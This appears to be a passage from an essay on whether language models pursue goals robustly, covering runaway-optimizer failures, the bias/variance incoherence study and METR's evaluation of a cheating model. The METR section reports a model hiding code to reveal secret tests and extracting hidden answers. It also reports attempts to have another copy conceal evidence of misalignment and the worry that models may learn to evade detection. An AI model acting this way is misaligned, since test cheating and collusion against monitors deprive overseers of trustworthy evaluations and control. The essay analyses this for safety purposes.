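While the investment models sometimes failed to maximize what they were supposed to, other models have increased a quantity they were supposed to keep steady. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on simple tasks of this kind, with 10 runs of 100 steps for each task. In one task, a model had to keep two numbers close to their targets while random changes pushed them up and down. At every step, it saw the current numbers and a reward that fell as either number moved away from its target.

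Both models mostly succeeded when there was one number to control, but they often failed with two. They would do well for a while and then let one of the numbers grow without limit. In one run, GPT-4o mini had already let the second number get far too high by step 30, and then began adding to it faster and faster:

| Step | Amount the model added | Distance above target |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 301 |
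| 31 | 15 | 309 |
| 32 | 20 | 327 |
| 33 | 25 | 354 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 |

At the end of this run, the first number was only 3 above its target.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare such failures to a runaway optimizer, and suggest that language models may fall back on maximizing a single quantity when they are confused. But GPT-4o mini's actions were reducing its reward, so it was not maximizing that. It was not maximizing the second number either, because it added 15 when it could have added 325. The regular steps of five look more like the continuation of a number sequence.

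In another task, the model divided 10 units per step between two goods, each of which became less valuable as the model collected more of it. In one run, GPT-4o mini chose 5 and 5, then 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, and so on to 0 and 10, which it was still choosing at step 100. It did this despite a hint to balance the two, although such hints improved results overall. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also propose that the model may be imitating itself, increasingly predicting its next action from its own recent ones. That seems to explain these two runs better than a hidden goal of maximizing does. It fits less well with another run, where GPT-4o mini overshot a target by more than 200 through small, irregular additions.

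The paper presents examples but no overall scores, so it is hard to tell how common the failures were. Some runs went well to the end. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain in a separate post, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, that averages would hide the point at which each run went wrong and which quantity the model favoured. They did most of the work in January and February 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how often newer models fail in this way. The results do show that an AI can overstock a warehouse with one product, as a maximizer might, without choosing its actions as a maximizer would.

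### Systematic errors and random ones

If an AI steadily pursues the wrong goal, its mistakes should all point in much the same direction. If it has no stable goal, or can't stick to one, its mistakes should be scattered. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which was the case by giving models the same task many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

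Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how widely its results scatter around their average. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error. Suppose that three AIs each have to make exactly 100 tonnes of diamond:

| Output, in tonnes | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 80 or 100, equally often | 100 | 100 | 50% |
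| 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually took at least 30 samples per question and adapted the formula to each kind of answer. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. This was not only because harder questions take longer. When they split the answers to each question into those with more and less reasoning than usual, the longer ones were more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

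For one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample. An AI with a firm goal of staying switched on would presumably have been more consistent, unless it was hiding that goal.

Among the Qwen3 models tested, which had up to 32 billion parameters, larger models' errors were more coherent on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed about the same or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

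Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 50 to 1 and variance falls from 50 to 9, incoherence rises from 50% to 90%, but total error falls from 100 to 10. The improved model is much closer to maximizing its score on the task. Scattered errors also don't rule out a stable goal, because an agent that consistently aims for the right answer may have to guess when it doesn't know it. Hägele and colleagues partly dealt with this on the multiple-choice questions by letting models give a probability for each answer.

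The tasks also had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives behind them were not meaningfully wrong. They expect systematic error to dominate when developers train a capable model on a badly specified goal. An AI whose trainers reward it for fake diamonds is such a case, so the results give little reassurance about it.

### A score that depends on cheating

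In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had pursued high scores in ways its testers had forbidden. METR was measuring the model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

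METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as trying to score better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task doesn't allow. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR was keeping secret. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

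The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It usually counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly, so the 11.3-hour figure may understate Sol's ability. If cheating counts as success, Sol gets credit for a day's work when it has only read the answer to a day-long task. Discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

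Passing the tests was a proxy for doing the work, and Sol could pass them without doing it. Reward models also failed as proxies when developers optimized against them too hard, but here the model found the gap itself, during the task. Sol's behaviour in those runs fits the goal of passing tests better than that of writing the requested program, so a high score was not evidence that Sol had the intended goal.

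It doesn't follow that Sol maximizes its score. METR believes that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. An agent that cared only about its score would respond to new wording only if it expected the wording to affect what would score well. METR's three estimates can't show whether Sol is such an agent, because they concern what Sol can do, not whether it took the best-scoring option available each time. To test for score maximization, researchers would need tasks in which they knew every way to cheat and could vary the reward for cheating.

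METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information.

### More capable systems

Drift, wasted effort and scattered errors are all evidence that present language models don't robustly pursue the goals people give them. It is much less clear whether more capable models will have the same weaknesses. The investment tests suggest that some of these weaknesses are shrinking, since most recent models resisted pressure that easily swayed 2024 models. Developers also have obvious reasons to make agents that stick to their tasks, and each such improvement removes an obstacle to robust maximization.

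Hägele and colleagues expect maximizing to remain difficult. A language model produces one word or action after another, and each changes what it will do next. Only a tiny fraction of the systems that could behave this way optimize a fixed goal. Small random errors also tend to accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them. The researchers conclude that advanced AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

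The argument about rarity is weak by itself, because training does not pick systems at random. Only a tiny fraction of possible programs play excellent chess, yet engineers have built many of them. An AI could also be dangerous even if it only roughly optimized a goal. The argument about accumulating errors is stronger, but it depends on how well future systems can correct themselves. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If bias² and variance were equal at first, averaging 10 answers would reduce incoherence from 50% to about 9%. An agent usually can't average its actions, since many are irreversible, but it could compare several plans before acting on one.

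As AI systems perform better, it will become harder to infer their goals from their behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a capable system with the wrong goal may seem helpful because being helpful serves that goal.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this meant OpenAI's monitoring would probably catch more serious problems, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR would be more worried by a later model that showed far fewer signs of misbehaving, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR of incidents that included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment, and METR saw Sol reasoning about the test environment. METR says that the usual tests before release cannot rule out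 that a model is evading detection, because this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.
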